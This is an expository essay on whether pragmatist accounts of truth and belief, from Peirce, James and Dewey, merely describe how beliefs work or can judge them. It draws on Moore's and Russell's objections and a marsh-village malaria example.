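# Is Pragmatism a Philosophy or a Descriptive Method? The Normative Objection to Pragmatist Accounts of Truth and Belief

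## What is the normative objection to pragmatism?

Pragmatism is a philosophical tradition whose members explain ideas, beliefs and truth by the part they play in action. It grew out of a discussion club that met at Harvard around 1870, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008). Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), a logician and scientist, first defined and defended the view. William James (1842–1910), a psychologist and philosopher, developed and popularized it. John Dewey (1859–1952) applied it to politics and education. Dewey saw knowing as one of many ways living creatures cope with problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Dewey*.

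All three explained beliefs by how they arise, how they guide conduct, how they fare under testing, and how people come to call some of them true. Critics reply that this is only a description, and that describing how a belief spreads does not show that anyone ought to hold it. The normative objection is that pragmatists only describe how beliefs work and so have no grounds for judging them.

### Descriptive and normative claims

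A descriptive claim is about how things are, such as how people form their beliefs. A normative claim is about what is correct or justified, or about what somebody ought to do or believe. "Most drivers here think the bridge is safe" is descriptive, while "They should not think so, because nobody has inspected it since the flood" is normative. The word "norm" can also refer to what is statistically common, as in the normal height of adult men. That use is descriptive, since a practice can be common without being right.

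The distinction is easy to lose because much of what pragmatists wrote about truth relies on words such as "satisfactory", "successful" and "settled", which can be read as either descriptive or normative. A successful method may be one that gets a person what he wants, or one that he is right to use.

### Belief, doubt and inquiry

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce listed three differences between believing and doubting. The two feel different. Belief guides desire and action, while doubt does not. Doubt is also an uneasy state that people struggle to leave, whereas they cling to what they already believe. To illustrate how belief guides action, Peirce cited the Assassins, who rushed to their deaths at their leader's command because they believed that obedience would win them everlasting happiness. Had they doubted this, they would have acted otherwise.

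A belief need not lead to action at once. A man sitting at home who believes that the ice on a pond is thin is ready to walk round the pond if he comes to it. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, Peirce described belief as a "rule of action" or, for short, a habit. On this view, beliefs that produce the same habits are the same belief, however differently people word them.

Inquiry is the activity that leads from doubt to settled belief. Peirce applied the word even to trivial matters. A passenger in a horse-car who hesitates between paying with a nickel and paying with five coppers is in doubt, and when he decides, he has reached a belief. Peirce admitted that it was odd to speak of "irritation" in such a case. He also concluded that "the sole object of inquiry is the settlement of opinion." He argued that a firm belief satisfies people whether it is true or false, even though they imagine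 that they want a true one. Since everyone thinks his own beliefs true, wanting a belief that one will think true adds nothing to wanting a firm belief.

Lecture slides from Manchester University compare that sentence with one from the same year by the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. Clifford's claim is plainly normative, whereas Peirce's, at least as it stands, is about what ends inquiry. A reader could accept Peirce's claim and still believe many things without any evidence.

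Dewey's account raises the same suspicion. He defined inquiry as the controlled change of an indeterminate situation, whose parts do not fit together, into a determinate and unified one. Suppes (1969), in *Nagel's Lectures on Dewey's Logic*, recalls that when the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel taught this definition in 1947, he quoted Bertrand Russell's remark that it would fit a drill sergeant at work on a group of recruits. A sergeant can turn a disorderly crowd into an orderly one without finding anything out. Nagel thought Russell's criticism was fair to that one sentence but not to Dewey, whose meaning a reader has to gather from many passages.

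### The pragmatic maxim and truth

The pragmatic maxim is Peirce's rule that the meaning of an idea lies in the conceivable practical effects of its object. In his 1878 paper, Peirce asks us to consider "what effects, that might conceivably have practical bearings", we take the object of our idea to have. He then says that "our conception of these effects is the whole of our conception of the object."

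For Peirce, to call a thing hard is to mean that many other substances will not scratch it. To call something wine is to expect it to look, taste and act on the body as wine does, and to be ready to treat it accordingly. Peirce therefore thought it senseless to say that a liquid has every sensible property of wine but is really blood. His word "conceivably" also covers effects that would appear in unlikely circumstances, so an idea keeps its meaning even if nobody tests it.

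Pragmatists then applied the rule to truth itself and asked what practical difference it makes to call a belief true. The rival correspondence theory holds that a belief is true when it agrees with how things are, whether or not anyone checks. James granted in *The Meaning of Truth* that true ideas agree with reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) reports that Peirce also accepted this formula, but found it only "nominally" right because it does not help an inquirer find true beliefs or see what they are good for.

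The classical pragmatists' accounts of truth all refer to what happens to beliefs. Peirce identified the truth with the opinion that all who investigate would agree on in the end. James tied it to what proves good or expedient to believe. Dewey came to prefer the term "warranted assertibility", meaning the status a claim has when it survives competent inquiry.

### The objection step by step

With these pieces in hand, the objection runs as follows.

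1. Pragmatists describe how beliefs arise, how they function and how people come to call them true, and their account contains nothing more.
2. No such description settles which beliefs are correct or which ones people ought to hold.
3. Nobody can judge beliefs without an account that settles this.
4. So pragmatism gives no grounds for judging beliefs.

According to the objection, pragmatist philosophy does not support the opinions pragmatists may hold about which beliefs are good. Their description may still be accurate in every detail.

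There is textual evidence for step 1. In *Pragmatism* (1907), James compared the work of Dewey and the Oxford philosopher F. C. S. Schiller with that of geologists and biologists, who observe a process, such as weathering, and extend it to all times. Dewey and Schiller started from the way an individual settles into new opinions. When an experience or contradiction strains his old beliefs, he gives up as little as he can, until he finds an idea that reconciles them with the new fact. "This new idea is then adopted as the true one," James wrote. A critic will point out that "adopted" describes what the individual does, and that he could adopt a falsehood in the same way. Peirce, too, later described his 1877 paper as an account of how the conception of truth "gradually develops", in a passage that the philosopher David Wiggins quotes in *Reflections on Inquiry and Truth Arising from Peirce's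 Method*.

But the words "nothing more" in step 1 are harder to defend. In the same paper, Peirce called reasoning good if it gives true conclusions from true premisses, "and not otherwise". This is a standard, and he stated it before giving any account of doubt and belief.

Step 2 goes back to David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that one cannot deduce what ought to be from what is. Nagel used a version of it against Dewey, whom critics had accused of confusing the origin of a belief with its validity. His example was the rule of inference that takes us from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Dewey treated the rule as an efficient habit people acquire from experience. Nagel replied that one can establish the rule's validity without relying on anything biology may reveal about how the habit arose.

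Peirce, himself a pragmatist, supplies some of the best support for this step. He wrote that a true conclusion would remain true if nobody felt any impulse to accept it, and he suggested that, on subjects remote from practice, natural selection might favour pleasing visions over accurate ones. These cases show only that describing how a belief arose, or how strongly it attracts us, does not settle whether it is correct. Step 2 covers every description a pragmatist could give, including a description of which habits of inference lead from truths to truths. Peirce called validity a question of fact, and it is not obvious that he was wrong.

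On a weak reading, step 3 seems true by definition, since judging a belief means calling it correct or incorrect, justified or unjustified. The argument depends on a stronger reading, on which a person needs a philosophical account of correctness before judging beliefs. Otherwise, a pragmatist could judge beliefs as competently as anyone else without needing his theory to justify doing so.

### The marsh example and three versions of the objection

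Suppose that people in a village beside a marsh get malaria every summer. They believe that bad air from the marsh causes it, so they build their houses uphill, away from the smell, and then get less malaria. The belief works, it lasts for generations, and everyone in the village agrees on it, but it is false. Mosquitoes that breed in the marsh carry the malaria parasite, and moving uphill helped because it took people away from the insects.

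Dewey, in *Logic* (1938), described a similar case, a medical practitioner who recognises and treats diseases skilfully from long experience without understanding their causes. He also explained error as a serious discrepancy between the means people use and the consequences that follow. The villagers have met no such discrepancy, because they moved to escape the fever and largely did. Dewey did expect habits that fitted past conditions to fail when conditions change, but that may not happen in the villagers' lifetimes.

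The pragmatic maxim does at least let a pragmatist explain how the villagers' belief differs in meaning from the correct one. Both beliefs recommend building uphill, but they disagree about whether a rain barrel beside the door is dangerous and whether a net that keeps out insects but lets in air offers protection. The critic asks what grounds the pragmatist has for calling one of the beliefs wrong when nobody in the village has ever hung a net.

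That demand can mean several things, and answering one may not answer the others. It may be a demand for a standard of correctness. If a pragmatist can cite only usefulness, durability and agreement, the bad-air belief counts as correct. If he still calls it false, he is relying on some further standard, and the critic is entitled to know what it is.

A separate objection is that pragmatists cannot explain why anyone ought to believe what is true, even if they can say what makes a belief correct. Suppose a pragmatist defines a correct belief as one that would survive every further test. A villager might grant that his own belief would fail and still see no reason to care, since his house is dry and his children are well. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which pawn moves are correct without giving anyone a reason to play chess.

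The remaining complaint concerns whole communities. Suppose the villagers care about being right. They consult their elders, count fevers high and low on the hill, and find the bad-air belief well established by every standard they recognise. A visitor who calls the belief false is making an external criticism, one that judges a practice by standards its participants do not already accept. If standards are habits that communities form as they settle their doubts, the visitor's standards seem to be only the habits of another community, and it is unclear why the villagers should defer to them.

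### Which step each reply denies

Peirce and James both have replies to step 1, the claim that their account only describes. The maxim is an instruction, and James wrote of pragmatism that "It is a method only", which would make it a way of proceeding rather than a report. He also explained the true as what is good in the way of belief, and "good" is a word of praise. In his later work, Peirce classed logic as a normative science, his name for a study of what is good or correct.

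Dewey denied step 2. The University of Houston's *Summary of previous chapters*, a set of course notes on his theory of inquiry, reports that he compared good and bad inquiry to good and bad farming. In both, past experience suggests what will be effective for our ends, and the end of inquiry is to reach warranted conclusions. A farmer who has found out which ways of ploughing keep the soil in place has learned something about how he ought to plough. Dewey's logic, as Suppes summarises it, describes inquiries and is also normative insofar as it sets standards for later ones. This is a conditional ought, which holds because of some interest or aim, as when a person who wants to hear a concert ought to buy a ticket.

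More recent pragmatists have tended to resist step 3. Richard Rorty, who did much to revive the tradition from the 1970s onward, held that people justify beliefs to one another by the standards they share and need no philosophical theory behind those standards. This reply gives up the possibility of criticizing those standards from outside. Huw Price points to a norm of truth in ordinary conversation, where speakers treat an assertion as faulty if it is not true, even if it is sincere and well supported. A philosopher can describe this norm and still follow it when speaking.

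Another reply disputes none of the four steps. A correspondence theorist who says that true beliefs agree with how things are has also given a description, and has not yet explained why anyone ought to have such beliefs. If step 2 is sound, it seems to count against correspondence theorists as well as pragmatists.

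## Is pragmatism only a method?

In the second lecture of *Pragmatism*, James wrote that pragmatism "does not stand for any special results" and is "a method only". He borrowed the Italian pragmatist Giovanni Papini's comparison of pragmatism to a hotel corridor. In one room a man is writing an atheist book, in the next someone is praying for faith, and in a third a chemist is investigating a substance. In two other rooms, one guest is constructing a system of metaphysics and another is showing that metaphysics is impossible. They all have to use the same corridor to get to their rooms.

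If James was right that pragmatism is only a method, the normative objection only partly applies, because a method tells people how to inquire and doesn't just describe how they do. But an atheist and a man at prayer cannot both be right about God, and the pragmatic method alone won't show which of them is.

### The squirrel

James illustrated the method with a dispute from a camping trip. He returned from a walk to find the party arguing about a squirrel on a tree trunk. A man on the far side runs round the tree to see the squirrel, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. Everyone agreed that the man goes round the tree, but they were evenly divided over whether he goes round the squirrel, and each side wanted James's vote.

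James asked what the campers meant in practice by "going round". If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does go round. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he does not, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time. A camper who knew every position of the man and the squirrel could answer both questions and would have nothing left to find out. James told the party they had no reason to keep arguing. Most accepted this, though one or two of the more heated campers called it an evasion and said they meant plain English "round".

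James was making a judgement when he said that the disputants had no occasion to go on. If a thunderstorm had broken up their argument, an observer could have described how the argument ended, but nobody would have concluded that it was idle. His general rule was that a dispute is idle if it would make no practical difference which side was right.

William James took an example from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Chemists had long argued over whether certain compounds contained a hydrogen atom that moved back and forth or were unstable mixtures of two substances. The compounds' properties seemed to fit both theories equally well. Ostwald thought no experiment could distinguish the theories, so the chemists might as well have been arguing over whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise. He was wrong, as Ludwig Knorr showed in 1911 by isolating two distinct forms of one such compound, ethyl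 acetoacetate, at very low temperatures. The pragmatic maxim survives Ostwald's mistake because it refers to conceivable effects, and he had overlooked some. But Ostwald could misapply the maxim only because it sets a standard for what people do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the maxim "a rule for clarifying the meaning of hypotheses", and rules are normative. The label "descriptive method" has some basis, since a person who applies the maxim ends up with a description of effects. But an instruction can lead to a description without being one, as when a surveyor is told to measure a beach from the high-water mark.

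James first called pragmatism "a method only", but later in the same lecture he added a second part, "a genetic theory of what is meant by truth", which explains how ideas become true. In the preface to *The Meaning of Truth*, he called this account the "pivotal part" of *Pragmatism*. The word "descriptive" fits the theory better than it fits the maxim, and James knew that his critics thought so. He presented them as objecting that truth must be what we ought to think, unconditionally, and that how we do think is a matter for psychology. He answered that pragmatists had tried to trace why people follow truth "and always ought to follow it". He therefore meant the theory to explain this obligation too, but the method's success in settling the squirrel dispute is no evidence that the theory does so.

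### What justifies the rule

In *The pragmatic theory of truth as developed by Peirce, James, and Dewey*, Geyer (1914) sets out the reason Peirce gave in 1878 for following his rule about meaning. Peirce based it on his account of belief as a habit that ends doubt. If the sole function of thought is to produce such habits, anything that accompanies a thought without affecting them is irrelevant to the thought's purpose and is not part of its meaning.

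Peirce's premises look like psychology, but his conclusion is a rule about how to treat ideas. He used the word "function" to get from one to the other. He knew that some people think for amusement and are annoyed when someone settles a question they enjoy discussing. He condemned their attitude as "the very debauchery of thought" instead of taking it as evidence that thought has another function.

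By 1903, when he lectured on pragmatism at Harvard, Peirce was dissatisfied with this argument. He said that facts of psychology could not support anything so fundamental, since people might alter their own nature, or their surroundings might alter it. If the maxim held only because people happen to think in order to act, it would no longer hold if they stopped. He wanted a proof as strict as those in mathematics. In manuscripts of 1907 he looked for one in his theory of signs, which he thought a person could accept without already being a pragmatist. Words explain a concept only by means of other concepts, which also need explaining. Peirce argued that the series can end in a habit of acting in certain ways in certain circumstances, because a habit does not need interpreting as a word does. This would be true of any creature that uses signs, whatever its psychology. He published neither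 the 1903 proof nor the 1907 one.

Peirce also corrected the maxim itself. Ochs (2009) quotes a 1905 draft in which Peirce wrote that he had doubted pragmatism for "very nearly twenty years". Peirce later said the main error in his original statement was its nominalism, which included the view that possibilities are not real. In 1878 he had imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything presses on it. He had said that calling it soft would be only a matter of how we arrange our language. He came to think the diamond was hard, because it would have resisted pressure. No experiment could have prompted this correction, because the diamond had burned up.

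A pragmatist might try to justify the maxim by its own results. Semioticon (2023), a website on the study of signs, asks what effects we should expect if pragmatism were true rather than false, and points out that no set of observed effects could establish such a general claim. We might expect disputes to end when people apply the maxim. The campers' dispute mostly ended, but the few who objected could say it ended because James had changed the subject.

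A more modest defence treats the maxim as a conditional ought. Someone who wants to know what he and his opponent disagree about ought to ask what difference it would make if one of them were right. This gives the campers a good enough reason to use the maxim, but it will not persuade someone who values an idea because it is mysterious.

In *Lessons from Pragmatism for Philosophers of Science*, Stump avoids the demand for proof by treating pragmatism as a stance, meaning an attitude or disposition rather than a doctrine. This clearly helps with fallibilism, the view that any belief may turn out to be wrong, because a person can stay open to correction without the contradiction of claiming to be certain of fallibilism. But dogmatism is a disposition too, so a pragmatist needs a reason to recommend his own. Stump's reason is that many past certainties have proved false.

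### Thirteen pragmatisms and three senses of "practical"

By 1908 pragmatists were defending a good deal besides the maxim. That year, in "The Thirteen Pragmatisms", the American philosopher Arthur O. Lovejoy counted thirteen positions that shared the name. Some are about what a judgement means, others about what makes it true or how to recognise its truth, and others about reality. Lovejoy argued that they are logically independent, so a philosopher can be a pragmatist about meaning without being one about truth. Such a philosopher might accept that "the ice is thin" means that it will crack under a man's weight, and still hold that the statement is true because it matches the actual state of the ice. Peirce himself separated meaning from truth, and Geyer quotes his remark that ideas "may be ever so clear without being true". Peirce and James also reached different accounts of truth by applying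 nearly the same rule to the word "true", so the rule does not determine either account.

Even pragmatism's theory of meaning came in more than one version. *The Meaning of Pragmatism* (Rydenfelt, 2009) reports that Lovejoy found two tests of meaning in James's writings. A statement may have meaning because its truth would lead to certain experiences, whether or not anyone believes it, or because believing it leads to certain experiences. Lovejoy thought the first test too strict and the second so loose that anything anyone had ever cared to believe would pass it. James admitted in a letter to Lovejoy that the two kinds of consequence are "logically different".

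Rydenfelt replies that a statement that passes either test also passes the other. A belief is a habit of action, and people change how they act because they expect something to happen. One objection is that believing in gremlins might comfort a person even if "gremlins exist" predicts nothing. Rydenfelt asks why the belief should comfort anyone if nothing would follow from its being true. Once we add that gremlins sabotage aircraft engines, the belief predicts crashes and gives people a reason to search the plane.

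Dewey thought that James had confused three uses of "practical", which he distinguished in his 1908 review of *Pragmatism*, reprinted in *Essays in Experimental Logic* (1916). When we ask what an object means, we want the right conception of it, and its practical effects are the responses it requires of us. An idea is a plan for changing things, and its meaning lies in the changes it aims at. When we ask what an accepted truth means, we want to know why it matters, and "practical" refers to good or bad results.

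Dewey's test case was James's treatment of design in nature. The traditional idea is that a "seeing force" runs the world, and James said the only pragmatic meaning he could find in it was a vague confidence in the future. Dewey asked whether this confidence was supposed to replace the idea of a seeing force or to be an extra benefit of believing in one. If it is an extra benefit, it comes from accepting that the force exists, so it cannot be evidence that the force exists.

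Dewey also imagined a person who drinks a liquid to test the idea that it is poison. The result is bad for him in every respect except that it fulfils the idea. Dewey held that only this fulfilment bears on whether the idea is true, and he denied ever having identified truth with any other satisfaction. This is a standard for judging ideas, which James had blurred by talking of good consequences. In *An Added Note as to the "Practical"* (1916), Dewey wrote that "pragmatic" meant only the rule of referring all thinking to consequences for both its meaning and its test. This rule goes further than Peirce's maxim, which covers only meaning.

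### Does the maxim leave ought-statements without meaning?

A theory that explains meaning by effects has trouble with statements about what ought to be. In *James's Pragmatic Maxim and the "Elasticity" of Meaning*, Jackman gives the example "eating meat is always wrong". People might go on enjoying meat forever even if this were true, so it seems to predict nothing. If only sensible effects count, as Peirce's 1878 paper suggests, the statement is meaningless. The pragmatic maxim would then face the same problem, since it tells us how we ought to treat our ideas.

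Conditional oughts avoid the difficulty. For example, "If you want to hear the concert, you ought to buy a ticket" implies that the ushers will turn away anyone without one. The maxim also avoids the difficulty if it is advice for people who want to know what they are arguing about. The difficulty remains for oughts that apply to people whatever they want, and the statement about meat is presumably one of them.

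Jackman answers on James's behalf by noting that James's version of the maxim mentions both the sensations we are to expect and the reactions we must prepare. Peirce had dismissed talk of wine that is really blood, but James thought that the Catholic doctrine of the Eucharist had great practical value, even though the bread looks and tastes the same after consecration. James did not say what the practical difference was, so Jackman supplies it. Catholics keep the leftover wafers in a tabernacle instead of throwing them away, and they bow to the altar when they enter the church.

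"Reactions" could mean what a belief causes people to do or what it calls on them to do. Jackman thinks that James needs both readings, but that what people actually do is a poor guide to the meaning of a moral belief. On the first reading, a man who thinks it wrong to eat meat but gives in whenever he smells a steak would turn out to believe that eating meat is wrong unless it looks really tasty. Yet his belief calls on him never to eat meat. James's remarks on the Absolute, an all-embracing mind in which evil is already overcome, also fit the second reading, because they concern what a belief entitles people to do. He said that people who believe in the Absolute have a right to "moral holidays", when they stop worrying about the world. Jackman notes that there is no real evidence that these believers were more inclined than others to take such holidays, and that many rejected the suggestion.

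It is hard to accept both this answer and Rydenfelt's reply to Lovejoy. A woman who gives up meat on principle may expect the same experiences whether or not she is right about the principle. On Rydenfelt's account she then has no genuine belief, which is implausible. It seems better to admit that a belief can guide conduct without predicting anything, and that Lovejoy was right to distinguish two tests.

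Jackman's answer also takes the word "should" for granted, since it explains a moral belief by what people who hold it should do. He then explains this "should" by extended inquiry. Someone who takes a raccoon in the dark for a cat should not have done so, because if he had looked further he would have concluded that it was a raccoon. This works well for raccoons, but it is much less clear what looking further would involve when the question is whether eating meat is wrong. Jackman also describes the end of inquiry by what a person would be justified in believing, and "justified" is another normative term. His answer still shows that a pragmatist can state an unconditional ought and mean something by it. Whether eating meat is wrong remains an open question, even for people who agree on what the statement calls for.

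### From clear ideas to correct beliefs

Suppose a visitor persuades the villagers by the marsh to apply the maxim. They see that the bad-air belief and the mosquito belief predict different things for children who sleep under fine nets. The maxim now does more than clarify their terms. If their whole conception of the cause consists of effects like these, then once they hang the nets and see the fevers stop, they have to accept that the bad-air belief was false as they meant it. They cannot still maintain that the air was to blame in some deeper sense.

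But someone has to hang the nets to test the beliefs, and the maxim contains no instruction to do so. A villager who understood both beliefs perfectly could keep the old one and leave the net in its box. The maxim also doesn't settle how many healthy summers are enough, or what to believe in the meantime, and a belief has so many conceivable effects that nobody will ever observe them all. The villagers therefore need a rule about evidence. Dewey's version, in which consequences test an idea as well as give its meaning, is at least the beginning of one. But it needs its own justification, because a villager can know exactly what he means by "bad air" and still ask why he should test the idea.

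## Does James's account make every useful belief true?

James's critics took him to hold that a belief is true whenever it is useful. If they were right, the villagers by the marsh have a true belief about bad air, and James cannot call it a mistake. James denied holding this view, but several of his sentences seem to state it. The main problem in reading *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, the sixth lecture of *Pragmatism*, is how those sentences fit with the rest of his account.

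### Agreement as leading

James began with the dictionary definition of truth as a property of some of our ideas, meaning their agreement with reality. He accepted this definition and said that his opponents, whom he called intellectualists or rationalists, did too. He and his opponents differed over what "agreement" means.

James accepted the popular view that a true idea copies its object, but only in some cases. If you shut your eyes and think of the clock on the wall, you get a fair copy of its dial. But unless you are a clockmaker, your idea of the works copies very little, and it is hard to see what an idea of the spring's elasticity could copy at all. Donaldson, in *What was James's Theory of Truth?*, finds this counterexample convincing. Someone in James's audience might have correctly believed that a falling weight drove the clock without being able to picture the mechanism.

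James then asked what difference it makes to anyone's life whether an idea is true or false. He answered that true ideas are those "we can assimilate, validate, corroborate and verify", and false ideas are those we cannot. In his example, a starving man lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow-path and thinks there is a house at the end of it. He follows the path to the house and saves himself. His idea agreed with the house by leading him there. Ideas usually lead us less directly than this. In the widest sense, James said, an idea agrees with a reality if it guides us to the thing or into its surroundings, or if it helps us handle the thing, or something connected with it, better (intellectually or practically) than if we disagreed.

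James added that calling such an idea useful because it is true means the same as calling it true because it is useful. Much of the later difficulty with his account comes from this remark. If the path had led to an orchard instead and the man had lived on apples, his idea would have been just as useful. But it would not have led him to a house, so by James's own description of leading, nothing would have verified it.

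People fully verify few of their beliefs. James's listeners took the object on the wall to be a clock without inspecting its works, used it to time the lecture, and found nothing to contradict the belief. They believed that Japan existed without having been there. "Truth lives, in fact, for the most part on a credit system," James wrote. Beliefs pass from person to person like banknotes, so long as nobody refuses them, but the system would collapse if nobody had ever verified anything directly. Since things come in kinds, a person who has examined one clock can also apply what they learned to others. James concluded that verifiability is as good as verification.

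People also cannot make a belief work just by liking it. James said that ideas have to agree with the facts we perceive, with relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and with the truths we already have, which a new theory must disturb as little as possible. The hundredth decimal of π, for example, has a definite value even if nobody has computed it, and anyone who needs the figure for an actual circle needs the right one. Beliefs about the past must also agree with reality. We cannot go back to Julius Caesar, but we can check our beliefs about him against the effects he left behind. James let taste decide only where two theories fit everything equally well, and then we prefer the simpler or more elegant one. Donaldson compares this to a constrained optimization problem, in which solutions must meet the constraints before they are ranked.

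### Three readings of James

Late in the lecture James gave the summary his critics quoted most, that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". He explained right conduct similarly, as whatever it is expedient to do. He immediately added that he meant "in the long run and on the whole of course", because a belief that fits all the experience in view may not fit later experience. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre of the universe, was expedient for centuries, but James called it absolutely false. By "absolutely" true he meant what no further experience will ever alter, an ideal point on which we imagine our temporary truths converging. But he also wrote that true ideas have only one quality in common, "that they pay", and he said in an earlier lecture that an idea is true so long as believing it is profitable to our lives.

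These remarks suggest three different accounts:

1. **Usefulness:** a belief is true if and only if it is useful to believe it.
2. **Verifiability:** a belief is true if and only if people can verify it.
3. **Survival:** a belief is true if and only if it would survive all further experience.

The words "if and only if" exclude exceptions in both directions. The usefulness account, for example, allows neither useful falsehoods nor useless truths.

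On the usefulness account, the villagers' belief that bad air causes malaria is true because it led them to move uphill, where fewer of them caught the disease. The belief might stop being true if a pedlar came selling mosquito nets and villagers refused to buy them because they still blamed the air, even though nothing about malaria would have changed. Requiring usefulness in the long run only delays the point at which the belief counts as false, and without the pedlar it would never count as false.

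The verifiability account does better, if verifying a belief takes more than finding some evidence for it. Fewer fevers on the hill are some evidence for bad air, but that belief would fail as soon as anyone tested it with a net. The mosquito belief passes this test, so a visitor who held it would be right before anybody in the village had checked. But the account has difficulty with cases that have left no trace. Suppose a shepherd died in the village three centuries ago, leaving no bones or records, and one villager thinks malaria killed him while another thinks something else did. Neither belief is verifiable, so it seems that neither is true.

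The survival account makes the bad-air belief false only if it covers what further experience *would* alter, but James wrote of what no further experience *will* ever alter. If the villagers all move to the city next year and forget about the marsh, no further experience will ever alter what they believed. To call the belief false in that case, James has to mean that it would have failed if people had gone on testing it, which is how Peirce came to state his own ideal limit of inquiry. James's remarks on hindsight support this reading. He said that when later experience leads us to a judgement about the past, what we then judge "*was* true", even though no past thinker had arrived at it.

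Donaldson takes the survival formula to be James's core thesis. On this interpretation, the statement about verification was a first approximation, and the remarks about profit loosely describe what James called relative truth. A belief is relatively true if a person can reasonably take it to be true on the evidence he has. This makes good sense of what James said about Ptolemy, but it leaves James open to a complaint by Henry Jackman, whom Donaldson quotes, that a temporary truth is no more a kind of truth than a purported spy is a kind of spy. Donaldson regards this as a quarrel about words, which is right as long as readers remember which sense James intends. But calling the villagers' belief "relatively true" only means that they had good reason to hold it, which doesn't answer the critic's question of whether it was correct.

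Donaldson finds James undecided on whether inquiry would converge on one system of beliefs or several. Common sense includes the belief that ripe bananas are yellow, while on some scientific views colours are an illusion, and James suggested that both might be true in different senses. If so, a belief could be correct by one ideal standard and incorrect by another. This would not make the bad-air belief correct, since villagers can hang a net without any science, but it would make "correct" a less definite word than most people suppose.

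### Useful falsehoods and useless truths

In *Professor James' "Pragmatism"* (1908), the English philosopher G. E. Moore found that James's statements implied four claims: that we can verify every true idea we have, that every idea we can verify is true, that every true idea is useful, and that every useful idea is true. He accepted only the second because, he argued, to verify an idea, strictly speaking, is to find evidence that proves it true. This concession does little to help James, since nobody can use "verify" to explain what "true" means if "verify" means "prove true".

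Moore's example of a useless truth is the belief of someone who idly counts the dots on the back of a playing card. He gets the number right but never thinks of it again or tells anyone, and he would have done better to spend the time on something else. Moore's example of a useful falsehood is the belief of a man who thinks his watch is right when it is slow, and so misses a train that is destroyed in an accident. Arthur Lovejoy raised the same two kinds of counterexample in 1908, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Donaldson's newer examples are a shy candidate who does better at an interview because he wrongly believes he is the best person for the job, and someone who memorizes the digits of the square root of 17.

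Moore also considered the phrase "in the long run". He allowed that all false beliefs might some day stop being expedient, but he saw no reason to assume it, since some religious beliefs might be false and stay useful for ever. The phrase also excludes far too many truths. At about a quarter past ten on the evening of 21 December 1907, Moore believed truly that a certain book was on a certain shelf, which helped him find it. Nobody ever had that belief again, so it could not be expedient in the long run.

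James clearly rejected the view that usefulness is enough to make a belief true in *The Pragmatist Account of Truth and Its Misunderstanders* (1908), a reply to his critics that takes up eight supposed misunderstandings. In the fourth, he has a critic ask how satisfaction can make beliefs true when errors are so often satisfactory. James answered that the critic had confused "indispensable" with "sufficient". He had always held that satisfaction was not enough unless the belief also led to a reality. If the reality were taken away, he would call the remaining beliefs false "in spite of all their satisfactoriness".

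It also deals with the slow watch. The man's belief led him to expect a train at the platform, but the platform was empty when he got there. The belief saved his life but failed as a guide to the time. Similarly, the villagers' belief led them uphill to better health, but not to anything in the air that causes malaria.

James could also answer the case of the dots. He had said in the lecture that we store extra truths for situations that may never arise, and that such truths can be practically irrelevant in the meantime. In 1908 he compared unused truths to coats that fit people who have never tried them on, and granted that "countless truths are valid, tho no thinker ever thinks them." On this view, the belief about the dots is true because anyone who counted them again would get the same number. Moore had required that a useful idea be useful on at least one occasion when somebody has it,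 but James did not need to accept that. However, "useful" then loses its connection with benefit, because the belief about the dots is useful only in the sense that it would guide anyone who needed it, even if nobody ever does.

Moore expected such a denial, but was not sure it would settle what James thought. He remarked that a man may sincerely assure us that he is not angry while his words make it plain that he is. One of James's notes to the same 1908 paper gives some support to Moore's suspicion. James imagined an "automatic sweetheart", a body without a soul that laughs, blushes and nurses us exactly as a loving girl would. He said nobody would regard her as a full equivalent, because people crave inward sympathy, not just its outward signs. The belief that a sweetheart is nothing more than this would therefore not work. He thought the same of a universe without God, and concluded that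 God "remains for most men the truer hypothesis". But he did not say here that belief in God leads to God. He relied entirely on the craving, and by his own rule in the main text, satisfying a craving is not sufficient for truth.

### What "true" means

The counterexamples show that usefulness and truth do not always occur together. Moore had another objection, which would hold even if they did. If usefulness were the only property that true ideas share, then the idea that William James exists would be true as long as it was useful, even if he had never existed. Moore thought the idea would plainly be false in that case. Two properties can always occur together without being the same property, so evidence that useful beliefs turn out to be true would not answer his objection.

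Russell (1910), in *Philosophical Essays*, objected to how pragmatists had reached their definition of truth. They asked what features of beliefs lead people to regard some as true and others as false, and assumed that the answer would give the meaning of "true" and "false". Russell replied that "true" does not mean "furthering our purposes" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). James seemed to be bringing in ethics when he called truth a species of good, but Russell thought that pragmatists used "good" for whatever satisfies desire. Whether a belief is true would then be a psychological question about whether it tends to satisfy desire. If Russell was right, James had not answered the normative objection by calling truth good, because "good" only described what people want. However, Russell's evidence for this use of "good" came from Schiller's writings, not James's.

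Russell put the point more bluntly in *A History of Western Philosophy*. When he says that Hitler exists, he obviously does not mean that believing in Hitler has good effects. A writer in The Harvard Crimson called this a "polemical rabbit punch" and replied that James was explaining something else, namely what a person says about a belief when he calls it true. The two claims do differ, since "Hitler exists" is about Hitler and "The belief that Hitler exists is true" is about a belief. But nobody can consistently accept one and reject the other. If calling the belief true meant only that it had good effects, a person could consistently accept that Hitler exists and deny that the belief is true, on the grounds that it does nobody any good.

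Russell's most useful criticism concerns the word "working". The law of gravitation works, in the scientist's sense, because the planets appear where the law leads us to expect them. It would still work in that sense if it didn't help with navigation or make anyone more virtuous. A pragmatist can reply that the scientist's purpose was to calculate the motions of the planets, and that the law serves this purpose. Russell called that a truism. If our purpose is to discover the truth, an answer that serves it will be true, but an answer that serves some other purpose need not be. In the marsh example, the bad-air belief served the villagers' purpose of avoiding the fever fairly well, but it would have served them badly if they had wanted to know the cause.

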